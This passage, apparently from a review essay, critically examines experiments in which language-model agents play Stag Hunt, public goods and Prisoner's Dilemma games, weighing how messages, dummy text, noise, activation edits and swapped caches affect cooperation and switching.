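A self-interested agent in the disclosed ring doesn't need much trust in the hidden player. Suppose both neighbours write "stag" and the agent thinks each is 95% likely to mean it. Hunting stag is then the better choice if the hidden player is more than 33% likely to hunt stag too. An outer agent in the star relies on two hidden players, each of whom must be more than 56% likely to hunt stag. Cooperation should therefore be more fragile in the star, as was observed.

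However, the agent may realise that the others also have incomplete information and may hesitate for the same reason. If it lowers its estimate of the chance that each of the three players hunts stag to 60%, the chance that they all do falls to about 22%, and hare becomes the better choice. So knowing about the limits can give even a sensible agent a reason to stop cooperating.

The models' responses differed. In the disclosed ring, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but DeepSeek only 8% and Mixtral 7%. Because one hare hunter ruins the hunt, the group rate of 5% overstates the change in the agents' choices. Undisclosed limits produced high cooperation in the other sets of models too, with group rates of 96% to 100% in the ring.

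The margins of error deserve some caution because the models ran at a temperature of zero, so the 20 games in a condition may be nearly identical. The reported margin of zero around the perfect scores is weak evidence of how the models would score with a slightly different prompt.

### When friendly words stop working

El Mir and colleagues also replaced one or two agents with a fixed program that always wrote "stag" and always hunted hare. Because the program's messages stayed the same, the main thing that changed after the first round was the record of what everyone had done. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag in the broadcast setting.

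| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 33% |
| One liar that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% |

Nearly all the agents hunted stag at first in response to the cooperative messages, but many stopped as soon as they saw a player break its word, even though the channel was still full of cooperative messages. The models again split into two types. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to hunting stag at some point. In games with one liar, the models that switched for good earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for the others.

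GPT-4o, which played in the other two sets, sometimes hunted hare before anyone had lied. It did so in 12 of the 27 games where the only liar was another player. In one of these games, all the players had written some form of "stag", but GPT-4o's reasoning treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty. This reasoning may not show why it chose hare, but it suggests that a message's appearance might matter as well as its meaning.

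When El Mir and colleagues added a liar to the disclosed star, the honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time if the liar was the hub and 28% if it was not, compared with 24% without a liar. They say that the two problems compound each other. The 13% figure fits that claim, but a liar outside the hub did no visible harm.

### Public and private channels

Private messages create similar uncertainty, because agents know that the others may be having conversations they can't read. Seyedin and colleagues compared four channel settings in their five-player public goods game, in which every group consisted of five copies of one model. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens and, in brackets, the share of choices in which an agent contributed anything.

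| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 (100%) | 16.6 (100%) | 20.0 (100%) | 19.9 (100%) |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 (99.5%) | 10.0 (100%) | 12.4 (100%) | 10.0 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 (97%) | 13.5 (98%) | 15.1 (100%) | 15.1 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 (55.5%) | 3.3 (31.5%) | 15.0 (99.5%) | 18.5 (93%) |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 (4.5%) | 12.2 (77.5%) | 19.0 (95%) | 19.0 (95%) |
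| Qwen Plus | 0.0 (0%) | 1.22 (15.5%) | 5.25 (55.5%) | 5.68 (62%) |

The average cooperation rate was 59% without messages, 70% with private messages and 92% in both settings with public messages. But Grok accounts for the whole gain from private messages. Excluding Grok, the average was 70% without messages and 69% with private ones.

The amounts contributed differ somewhat from the cooperation rates in how they respond to messages. Claude contributed in every round under all four settings, so its cooperation rate did not change, but private messages raised its average contribution from 10.0 to 16.6 tokens. Across all six models, the average contribution was 5.9 tokens without messages, 9.5 with private messages and 14.5 with public ones. A private channel can therefore increase contributions, but much less than a public one, and the effect depends heavily on the model.

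Gemini is the only model whose cooperation rate fell with private messages, but its baseline is very unstable. In a separate experiment, also without messages or a manager, Gemini contributed 96% of the time, about 40 points above its baseline here. That gap is larger than the 24-point fall. DeepSeek's baseline also varied, from 64% in the separate experiment to 97% here. Each figure comes from only five games, so one game switching from full participation to none moves the rate by 20 points. Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variation and advise caution about differences of a few points, but for Gemini even a large difference may be due to chance.

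Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages work better than private ones because they create norms, while private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. But nobody could enforce public promises in these games either, since there was no manager to punish anyone, and there were no elections in which to trade votes. Qwen broke about a third of its public promises but still contributed far more often with public messages than with private ones.

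A simpler explanation is that the private channel delivered fewer messages. A public message reaches all four other players and a private one reaches only one, so if each of the five agents writes one message, the public channel delivers 20 and the private channel five. A fairer comparison would let each agent send the same private message to all four partners. If cooperation then matched the public condition, the number of messages would be the likely cause. If it stayed lower, it would matter that everyone knows what everyone else has heard.

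The silent condition was not entirely neutral either, because its prompt told agents that they could not communicate and should base their contribution only on the state of the game. This instruction might have discouraged them from thinking about the group. If so, some of the gain from messages came from removing the instruction.

First-round contributions can show whether a message channel affects cooperation before agents read any messages. The printed prompt asks for an agent's messages and its contribution in a single reply, so agents cannot read the current round's messages before they contribute. Any first-round difference between the conditions must therefore come from the wording, the act of writing or the knowledge that others can speak. The published rates average over all 20 rounds, so they do not show whether there was a first-round difference. In the two-player conflict game,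 where agents also chose their first action before reading any message, the full reduction in war appeared in the first period. A similar first-round gap here would mean that announcing a channel can encourage cooperation before anyone reads a message, even though agents in the disclosed ring had a working channel and almost never coordinated.

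## Replacing the message while the game history stays fixed

In their replay experiments, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari kept the channel and changed only the text that agents read. The silent agents behaved very oddly in the live games that supplied the recorded decisions, and this affects how to interpret all of the study's results.

### Talking agents change their action less often

The researchers tested four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player Stag Hunt, they played Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating with a defector. In Harmony, a player always does better by cooperating. Each game came in six settings: a neutral one, competing firms, environmental policy,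 a close friendship, a workplace project and diplomacy. The researchers ran 100 games with messages and 100 without for every combination of model, game and setting, for a total of 19,200 games.

The main outcome was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. This measures persistence rather than cooperation, because an agent scores zero whether it defects or cooperates ten times in a row. On average, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. The table shows the rates without and then with messages.

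| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.2% → 13.1% | 99.5% → 12.6% | 93.3% → 10.1% | 99.8% → 9.3% |
| Granite | 95.2% → 23.6% | 98.5% → 19.1% | 80.5% → 14.7% | 92.7% → 15.5% |
| Gemma | 44.0% → 21.5% | 53.8% → 25.8% | 16.7% → 11.5% | 13.4% → 11.0% |
| Falcon | 52.3% → 35.5% | 42.5% → 30.3% | 25.1% → 24.6% | 27.9% → 24.1% |

Qwen and Granite account for about 87% of the average fall in switching. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lorè and colleagues found that messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and increased it in five. All five increases involved Gemma or Falcon in the friendship or workplace setting.

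The researchers reported cooperation separately. The action labelled A was the mutually beneficial one in every game, and messages raised its share of choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's share rose from 59% to 82%, and the share of rounds in which both players chose A rose from 42% to 72%. Average payoffs also rose in all four games, so the agents were not settling on an arbitrary action. These gains, too, came mainly from Qwen and Granite. In the Stag Hunt, Falcon chose A about 86% of the time with or without messages.

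### The silent agents were alternating

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents and 83.2% of Granite's changed their action at all nine opportunities, alternating between A and B until the game ended.

An agent that alternates for ten rounds chooses A exactly five times, whatever the payoffs are. Without messages, Qwen's agents accordingly chose A in 44% to 50% of rounds in each of the four games. With messages, they mostly stayed on A, and the rate rose to between 91% and 94%. For Qwen, the fall in switching and the rise in cooperation are largely the same change in behavior.

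The alternation made little strategic sense. In Harmony, two players who always choose A earn 5 points each per round. If they alternate in step, they average 2.5, and if they alternate out of step, they average 2. Without messages, Qwen's agents averaged 2.37. Messages raised this to 4.68, but cannot have done so by resolving a conflict of interest, because the selfish and cooperative choices in Harmony are the same.

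Only 12% of Qwen's perfectly alternating pairs in Snowdrift took turns, with one player cooperating while the other defected. The rest cooperated together and then defected together, which averages 1.5 points each. Taking turns could be sensible, since it averages 3 points each, the same as always cooperating. The players who alternated in step were not copying each other's last move, because two copiers who open with the same action repeat it forever, and two who open with different actions take turns.

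Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency not to repeat the last action would produce what they observed. They did not vary how the prompt presents earlier rounds, so they could not separate this tendency from strategic instability.

The prompts make this explanation plausible. Silent agents had to reply with only a single letter, so the model's side of the conversation was a string of letters. Talking agents wrote a sentence between letters. If the model tends to avoid repeating its previous reply, any sentence might break the pattern, even one unrelated to the game. The gain from messages would then come from interrupting this habit, and their content could be irrelevant.

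Language models do alternate too much in at least one other task. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models to simulate sequences of coin flips. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 often wrote heads and tails in strict alternation. The rate also depended on layout. When Llama 3 wrote the letters without spaces, its alternation rate fell from 65% to 38%, below the 50% expected of a fair coin. These results are only suggestive for games, because a model asked to simulate coin flips has a reason to vary its answers that a player in Harmony lacks.

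Two other experiments give partial evidence about the cause. Lore and Heydari saw the same instability in silent Qwen and Granite agents at a temperature of zero, so random sampling does not explain it. Ye and colleagues varied how the prompt presented earlier rounds, using a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and found fairly small effects on cooperation. But alternation can be invisible in a cooperation rate, because an agent that alternates and one that chooses at random both cooperate about half the time.

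A software setting could also be the cause. The researchers ran the models through Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, and did not set its repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* now lists the penalty as off by default, but older documentation lists a mild penalty as the default, and the researchers did not keep a complete record of the software used in the original runs. Still, the penalty is a less likely cause than the habit. It covers the last 64 tokens by default, and the instruction to choose an action names both letters three times within about that span, so the penalty would probably have affected A and B in much the same way. Rerunning a few silent games with the penalty explicitly off would show whether it was the cause.

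Breaking the habit would not by itself explain why the agents settled on A. They may have chosen A because it was the cooperative action, but it was also always the first option and always had the same letter. If the agents preferred the first option, alternating would have hidden that preference, and it would look like cooperation once they stopped. With messages, the four models chose A 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 90% of the time in Harmony. The difference is small given that A always earns less in the current round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and always earns more in Harmony, although repeated play can justify cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lorè and colleagues did not rerun the games with swapped labels or a different order, and they list this as an unresolved question.

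### A measure of expected switching

For the follow-up experiments, the researchers took 20 games with messages from each combination of model, game and setting, which gave them the 38,400 decisions. Because the replays record probabilities rather than choices, the researchers had to calculate switching instead of observing it.

Let *p* be the probability of choosing A in one round and *p*′ the probability in the next. If the two choices are independent draws, the chance that they differ is

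*E* = *p*(1 − *p*′) + (1 − *p*)*p*′.

Rearranging the terms gives

*E* = (*p*′ − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)].

The first term is probability drift, which is large when the model's preference changes between rounds. The part in square brackets is action uncertainty, which is large when the model has no clear preference within a round.

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 in one round and 0.5 in the next, the chance of a switch is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. Drift contributes (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and uncertainty contributes 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. A model that stays at 0.5 in both rounds has the same chance of a switch, all from uncertainty. A model that is certain of A and then certain of B has a chance of 1, all from drift. The silent Qwen agents show this last pattern.

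Like the live switching rate, this measure cannot distinguish cooperation from defection. A model has an expected switching rate of 0.095 whether it gives A a probability of 0.95 in both rounds or 0.05 in both.

Treating the choices as independent can also mislead, because an agent sees its first action before it chooses the second. For example, an agent that is equally likely to pick either action at first, and then repeats its choice with 95% probability, would switch 5% of the time, but the formula gives 50%. The measure is therefore better for comparing different texts at the same decisions than for predicting how often agents would switch.

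### Seven versions of the latest message

Each decision was replayed with seven versions of the current message. The real messages were vaguer than one might expect in a cheap-talk experiment, because the instructions limited agents to one short sentence and told them not to reveal which action they would choose.

For the dummy text, the researchers used four trivial facts: "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." In the plain version, a heading described the facts as extra unrelated text. In the partner-formatted version, they appeared as a message from the counterpart. The table shows how much each version reduced expected switching compared with deleting the current message, in percentage points. A negative number means more switching.

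| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, shown as the partner's | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Plain dummy text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
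| Partner-formatted dummy text | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dummy text made Qwen, Falcon and Granite steadier, which supports the worry that any text can have an effect. The four trivial facts worked about as well as the partner's message for Falcon, and better for Granite.

However, the replay does not test whether meaningless text would have stopped the alternation, because the earlier messages were still in the history and the agents had mostly settled down. If deleting the latest message had brought back the habit from the silent games, Qwen's switching should have risen by about 83 points, the difference between the silent and talking games, but it rose by 13. Testing the habit explanation directly would require live games in which the agents see or write dummy text from the first round.

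### The choice of control decides the answer

The effect of a real message is the difference between its row and the row for its replacement. The estimated effect differs greatly across the three obvious replacements.

| Partner's real message compared with | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Plain dummy text | 5.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −3.2 |
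| Partner-formatted dummy text | 21.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

Depending on the comparison, the same Granite decisions can correctly be described as showing that the latest message has almost no effect, that it does slightly worse than four trivial facts, or that its content adds 10 points. For Qwen, the message helps in every comparison, but the largest estimate is nearly four times the smallest.

Partner-formatted dummy text increased switching in all four models, even though it looks like the best control for a content effect because it changes only the words and keeps the heading, position and apparent sender the same. Part of the measured advantage of real messages is therefore harm done by the control. For Granite, this harm accounts for the whole difference, since the dummy text added 10.9 points of switching and the real message added 0.8. For Qwen, the harm accounts for 8.2 of the 21.1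 points, and the benefit of the real message accounts for the other 12.9.

The dummy text, like any nonsense attributed to a partner, may make the agent doubt its partner. The 21.1-point figure may therefore reflect the difference between a sensible partner and a strange one. A control with an ordinary but uninformative message would probably give a smaller number.

Plain dummy text has a heading that labels it as unrelated, which in effect gives the agent permission to ignore it. The other heading presents the text as coming from the agent's counterpart. When the same four facts appear under the counterpart heading instead of the unrelated one, Qwen drops 15.6 points and Granite drops 13.3. This gap combines the effect of naming a speaker with the effect of no longer calling the text unrelated. Real messages also differ from plain dummy text in content, heading and apparent source, so comparing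 the two changes all three.

The split between drift and uncertainty shows what the dummy text can and cannot do for Qwen:

| | Less drift | Less uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 4.2 | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Plain dummy text | 1.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

Almost three quarters of the reduction in uncertainty also occurs with the trivial facts. The partner's message does much more than the trivial facts to keep Qwen's preference from drifting between rounds, though the difference is only about 3 points. Lorè and colleagues interpret this as two separate effects, with generic text making the model more decisive and strategic content making it more consistent. That interpretation fits the figures for Qwen but not those for the other models. Falcon's improvement comes mainly from lower uncertainty. In Gemma and Granite, the partner's message also lowers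 uncertainty, but it increases drift enough to cancel the benefit, leaving a total near zero.

### The agent's own words under the partner's name

The first two rows of the replay table help separate the meaning of a message from the information it carries about this partner. In the second row, the program presents the agent's own sentence from that round as the partner's. The sentence is fluent, on topic and suited to the stage of the game, so it avoids the strangeness of the dummy text, but it isn't what the partner said.

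Replacing the partner's message with the agent's own sentence made no measurable difference for Qwen. Expected switching fell by 13.1 points with the agent's own sentence and 12.9 with the partner's. In the other three models, the agent's own sentence did slightly better than the partner's. There is therefore no sign that any benefit from the latest message came from information only the partner had.

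The agents may still have responded to what they read. Both players ran on the same model, had seen the same rounds and were told not to disclose their actions, so their sentences were probably nearly interchangeable. The result suggests that Qwen responds to a type of message, and that a sentence it could have written itself is enough to produce that response.

Qwen's switching depended much more on who appeared to have sent the message than on who wrote it. A sentence written by the partner reduced switching by 12.9 points when it was attributed to the partner and by 4.4 when it was attributed to the agent itself. For a sentence written by the agent, the reductions were 13.1 and 4.7. Since the words are identical within each pair, the difference of more than 8 points must come from how the prompt presents them.

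These conditions also partly test whether an agent's own words anchor its next choice. When Qwen saw its latest message labelled as its own, its expected switching fell by less than it did with plain dummy text. For Gemma and Granite, seeing their own message made almost no difference. An agent's latest message therefore does not seem to strongly affect its next move, at least when the agent was not allowed to name that move. Its earlier messages could still matter, because they stayed in the history under every condition.

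### Friendly and selfish messages after cooperation and defection

In a second replay, the researchers replaced the partner's message with one of two sentences that a partner might plausibly send. In one, the partner said it intended to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the other, that it intended to prioritise its own score. The program also rewrote the summary of the previous round so that the agent had chosen A and the partner had chosen either A or B. This gave four combinations of message and partner behaviour for each of the 38,400 decisions.

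The table shows how much more switching the selfish message produced than the friendly one, in percentage points.

| Model | After the partner chose A | After the partner chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | 39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | 19.9 | −12.7 |

After a partner has cooperated, a selfish announcement unsettles the agent more than a friendly one does. After a partner has defected, the friendly announcement unsettles Gemma and Granite more, and Qwen slightly more. Agents may stay steadier when the partner's words match its record. This would fit the games of El Mir and colleagues, where a partner's friendly words lost much of their effect once the other agents had seen it break its word.

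Lorè and colleagues summarise the interaction as half the difference between the two columns. This is [11.9 − (−24.3)] / 2 = 18.1 points for Gemma, 20.3 for Falcon, 16.3 for Granite and 3.4 for Qwen. Averaging the columns would give Granite a message effect of under 4 points, hiding most of its response. The interaction was already present in the early rounds and did not build up steadily over the game.

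This is the study's best evidence that content matters, because both messages are on topic, similarly worded and formatted the same way. Deleting the latest message barely affected Gemma and Granite, but changing a friendly sentence to a selfish one moved their expected switching by 12 to 24 points. The two results are compatible if most of the real messages were friendly and arrived in games that were already going well. A sudden announcement of selfishness could then have a much larger effect than the removal of one more reassurance.

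The order is reversed for Qwen, which responded most to the deletion of a message but least to the difference between a friendly and a selfish one. In Snowdrift, its interaction was indistinguishable from zero. A strategic sentence from the partner apparently steadies Qwen even when the sentence is selfish, which reassurance does not easily explain.

The outcome is still switching, so the results do not show how often the agents cooperated after each message. An agent that reads a selfish message from a defector could switch less often because it settles on defection. The rewritten summary may also have confused some agents. It always listed the agent's choice as A, but the conversation still contained the agent's actual reply, which would sometimes have been B. In the first round, the summary described a previous round that never took place.

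### Removing a direction inside the model

In the third experiment, which used only the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lorè and colleagues changed the models' internal states. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Qwen and Falcon both have 28 layers, so the researchers could compare them at the same depths.

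At every second layer, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model chose an action, once after the friendly message and once after the selfish one. They averaged the activations for each message and subtracted the selfish average from the friendly one, which gave a direction in the model's internal space from selfish to friendly. Each average included equal numbers of cases in which the partner had last cooperated and last defected, so the partner's last action should not affect the direction.

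They first added this direction to the activation in decisions they had not used to calculate it, and checked whether each model moved towards A. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length. In the early layers, the effects were small and sometimes pushed the models away from A. From about layer 18, the calculated direction pushed both models towards A more than the random one did.

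In the second test, agents played full ten-round games, and the researchers removed the activation's component along the direction each time an agent chose an action, but not when it wrote a message. Removing it at any layer up to the 18th caused no significant increase in switching. Removing it at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Each comparison used 60 pairs of games with matching settings and random seeds.

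Qwen still strongly favored one action within a round. On average, it was about as uncertain as a model that gives its preferred action a probability of 97%. The action it favored changed between rounds, much as it had for the silent Qwen agents.

The experiment lacks the control needed to show that the researchers had found the component through which messages steady the agents. They used a random direction as a control when adding to the activation, but not when removing part of it. Damaging a late layer in some other way might also have disrupted the agents' play. The same removal did no harm in earlier layers, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the late layers may be more sensitive.

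Even removing a random direction would be a weak control. A model's activation has thousands of dimensions and usually has almost no component along a random direction, so removing that component would change very little. A stricter test would remove a direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the original but is unrelated to the game, such as the difference between the activations for two sentences about the weather.

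The direction could also be interpreted as a leaning towards an action, whatever its source, because it is the difference between a friendly message that favours A and a selfish one that favours B. Removing that leaning would disturb an agent's choices even if the agent had never read a message. If so, the alternation in the silent games may be how Qwen plays when it has no strong preference for A. Lorè and colleagues could test this by checking whether real messages strengthen the component in live play, and whether adding it to silent agents stops them from alternating.

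## Random and swapped messages in live play

Buscemi and colleagues tested how a whole game goes when the messages carry no meaning, which replaying single decisions cannot show. They ran complete games under eight kinds of messaging, and in two of these the messages were random numbers from a program instead of anything the agents had written.

### From silence to natural language

GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and Harmony. The prompt gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and no agent knew its partner's. The researchers ran 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games for every combination of model, game, personality pair and kind of messaging, or 26,880 games in total.

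| Messaging | What each agent writes | What both agents read before acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Natural language | A message in English | Both messages |
| Instructed numbers | Ten numbers, as a message to the other player | Both sequences |
| Requested random numbers | Ten random numbers, with no stated purpose | Both sequences |
| Injected noise | Nothing | Sequences from a random-number generator, in place of messages |

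The last three rows each came in a decimal and a hexadecimal (base 16) version, which makes eight kinds in all.

The injected-noise and silence conditions use the same prompt, which doesn't ask agents to write messages, so comparing them isolates the effect of the displayed numbers. The natural-language condition differs from silence in more ways, because its prompt also instructs agents to stay in character, treat the scenario as a real situation instead of a game, and "be convincing".

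An earlier version that Buscemi and colleagues released in January 2026 used only GPT-4o, because Claude and Mistral had played too erratically in preliminary runs. It also listed Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for the Snowdrift game, an error the later version corrects.

### Noise is not a neutral placebo

Noise had its clearest effect when two cooperative Mistral agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated 61% of the time with decimal noise and 57% with hexadecimal noise, but at least 85% of the time in each of the other six conditions, including silence. Cooperation averaged 59% across the two noise conditions and 95% across the other six.

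Using noise as the baseline would therefore exaggerate the benefit of real messages, much as partner-formatted dummy text did in the replays. With natural language, these agents cooperated at least 98% of the time, which is at least 37 percentage points more than with decimal noise but at most 15 points more than with silence.

Comparing messages with noise can also make them look harmful when they increase cooperation relative to silence. In the repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in the final round with any kind of messaging than with none, and noise often raised cooperation most. When a cooperative and a selfish Claude agent played repeated Snowdrift, final-round cooperation was 33% with noise and 8% with either natural language or instructed decimal numbers.

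Buscemi and colleagues interpret the Mistral result as noise destabilising a cooperative norm, but their margin of error suggests that exactly one player defected in most games with noise. They report a gap of 36 points between noise and the other conditions, with a margin of about 4. If each player had independently cooperated 59% of the time with noise, the margin would have been about 7 points. The smaller margin fits only if nearly every noise game had one defector or none, with exactly one in about 82% of them.

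The two players used the same model and personality, so they differed mainly in whether they were player 1 or player 2. If one of these two positions usually defected, the cause may be a quirk in how the prompt shows the sequences to that player rather than a general loss of trust. The published rates average over both players, but the researchers could check this by calculating a separate rate for each.

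Numbers that the agents wrote themselves reduced cooperation much less. Mistral still cooperated at least 85% of the time when each agent had to output ten random numbers. The reason may be that those agents had seen a request for numbers, while agents in the noise condition saw unexplained sequences in place of messages. This would fit the replay experiments, in which trivial facts disrupted cooperation more when the prompt presented them as a partner's message.

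### When natural language lowers cooperation

Natural language lowered cooperation in several settings with at least one selfish agent. The table shows some of the differences the researchers tested. Rates for repeated games cover only the final round.

| Model and game | Personalities | Natural language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-shot Stag Hunt | Mixed | 35% | 52% with no messages |
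| DeepSeek, one-shot Stag Hunt | Mixed | 37% | 88% across all other kinds |
| DeepSeek, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 33% | 74% across all other kinds |
| DeepSeek, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 18% | 96% with numbers of any kind |
| GPT-4o, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 14% | 0% with no messages |
| GPT-4o, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Mixed | 53% | 19% with numbers of any kind |

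The content of the messages could explain the declines. In one printed exchange, a cooperative GPT-4o agent proposed that both players cooperate, and its selfish partner replied that "the ideal route" was for both to defect. An agent that believes such a message has a good reason not to hunt stag.

Differences in the instructions could also contribute to selfish DeepSeek agents' lower cooperation rate with natural language. Only the natural-language prompt tells agents to treat the scenario as real and to be convincing. Both that prompt and the request for instructed numbers tell agents to stay in character, which may make a selfish agent act more selfishly whatever its partner writes. That shared instruction alone does not explain the lower rate, because selfish DeepSeek agents still cooperated more than 54% of the time with instructed numbers in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

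According to the printed prompt for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, only the final round's penalty will count. The first nine moves are therefore a form of cheap talk, and even the silent agents can use them to signal what they plan to do in the last round.

### Signalling without listening

None of these differences in cooperation shows that an agent used the information in a message. The earlier distinction between positive signalling and positive listening comes from work on small neural networks trained by trial and error. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that agents can signal even when no other agent could be listening.

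Their agents played games with two, four or eight actions per player and new random payoffs in every round. Each agent sent a symbol before acting. The researchers measured signalling with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action. This is how much knowing one helps you predict the other, so a score of zero means the symbol is no help in predicting the action.

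In the two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.202. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although no agent could have learned anything from its partner's symbols.

This happened because each agent used the same network layers to choose its symbol and its action, so whatever determined the action also affected the symbol. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for the two outputs, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The GovSim transcripts have the same weakness, because a language model also uses one network to write messages and choose actions.

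Experimenters can test listening by changing the message and watching the receiver. They can also test signalling by changing what the sender knows or plans and checking whether its message changes.

When Lowe and colleagues ran the listening test, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of two-action games and more than 97% of larger games. The agents had little need for the symbols because they could already predict each other's actions from the payoffs. Copies of the same language model may also be able to predict each other's actions without messages.

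Under the original definition, an agent is listening if its behaviour changes at all when a message is replaced with a blank (a vector of zeros). *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand" and proposes a stricter version. The Mistral agents could count as listening to noise under the weak definition, because unexplained numbers changed what they did. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its messages suddenly become zeros, even if those messages never contained useful information. A stricter test replaces the message with another plausible one.

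### Whether the agents used the numbers

Buscemi and colleagues first checked whether the instructed numbers had any structure. All four models mostly reused a few symbols, often numbers from the payoff table. In GPT-4o's one-shot Harmony games, for example, 65% of the decimal numbers were 5, the reward for mutual cooperation.

The researchers summarised this structure with entropy, which is high when a sender uses all its symbols about equally often and low when it uses a few repeatedly. But as Lowe and colleagues point out, low entropy doesn't show that agents are signalling or listening, because an agent that always sends the same symbol also has low entropy. In 18 of GPT-4o's Stag Hunt games, a cooperative agent sent only 4s and its selfish partner replied with only 3s. The cooperative agent then hunted stag in nine of these games and hare in the other nine, so its partner could not have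 told from the messages which it would choose.

To test for listening, the researchers took the most frequent symbol in each received sequence and calculated its mutual information with the receiver's action. They then shuffled the messages between games 300 times to see how much would arise by chance. The table counts the combinations of model, game, personalities and number format that showed a significant association in one-shot play.

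| Source of the numbers | Significant associations |
|---|---|
| Instructed numbers | 21 of 60 |
| Requested random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Injected noise | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results per row. The researchers conclude that agents respond to numbers written by other agents, while noise "leaves decisions untouched".

The zero mutual information for noise does not support that conclusion, because the test measures whether an agent's action depends on which numbers it received, not whether receiving numbers at all changed the action. If every random sequence made a Mistral agent equally likely to defect, the mutual information would be zero no matter how much cooperation fell.

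The agents' personalities may also be a simpler explanation for the positive results. The test pools the decisions of both players, whose personalities differ in a third of the combinations. In GPT-4o's most common Snowdrift exchange, the cooperative agent sent 3s and cooperated, while the selfish agent sent 5s and defected. If every game went this way, receiving 5s would perfectly predict cooperation, and receiving 3s defection, even if neither agent read the numbers. Random noise does not depend on personality, so it could not produce this pattern.

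Shuffling messages only among agents in the same role would remove the problem, but the paper describes a plain shuffle across games. About a third of the tests with agent-written numbers were significant, roughly the share expected if mixed pairs produced most of the associations. Reporting the significant tests by pair of personalities would show whether they did.

Even a corrected test would leave some ambiguity about whether player 2's message affected player 1's action. Player 2 writes after reading player 1's message, so its reply can reflect that message. In one game, player 1 sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence and player 2 continued it. An association between player 2's numbers and player 1's action could therefore come from player 1's own message. Tests of player 2's action don't have this problem, because player 1 writes first. Replacing the received message just before the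 agent acts would avoid the problem.

### Swapped messages in non-text channels

Several studies in 2026 ran this stricter test on language models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. In one such system, LatentMAS, one agent passes the next its key-value cache, the numbers a model stores as it reads so that it can use earlier tokens later.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the cache just before the receiver used it. They tried a cache from another question, a cache of zeros, and random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real cache. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

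| Cache received | Accuracy | Apparent benefit of the real cache |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 75.2% | |
| From another question | 74.8% | 0.4 points |
| Zeros | 60.5% | 14.7 points |
| Random, same mean and spread | 0% | 75.2 points |

The real cache looks almost useless, fairly useful or indispensable depending on what replaces it. The receiver evidently needed a well-formed cache, but which question it came from hardly mattered. With a random cache matched to the real one's mean and spread, the receiver answered none of 2,500 questions correctly, so the matching did not make the random cache neutral.

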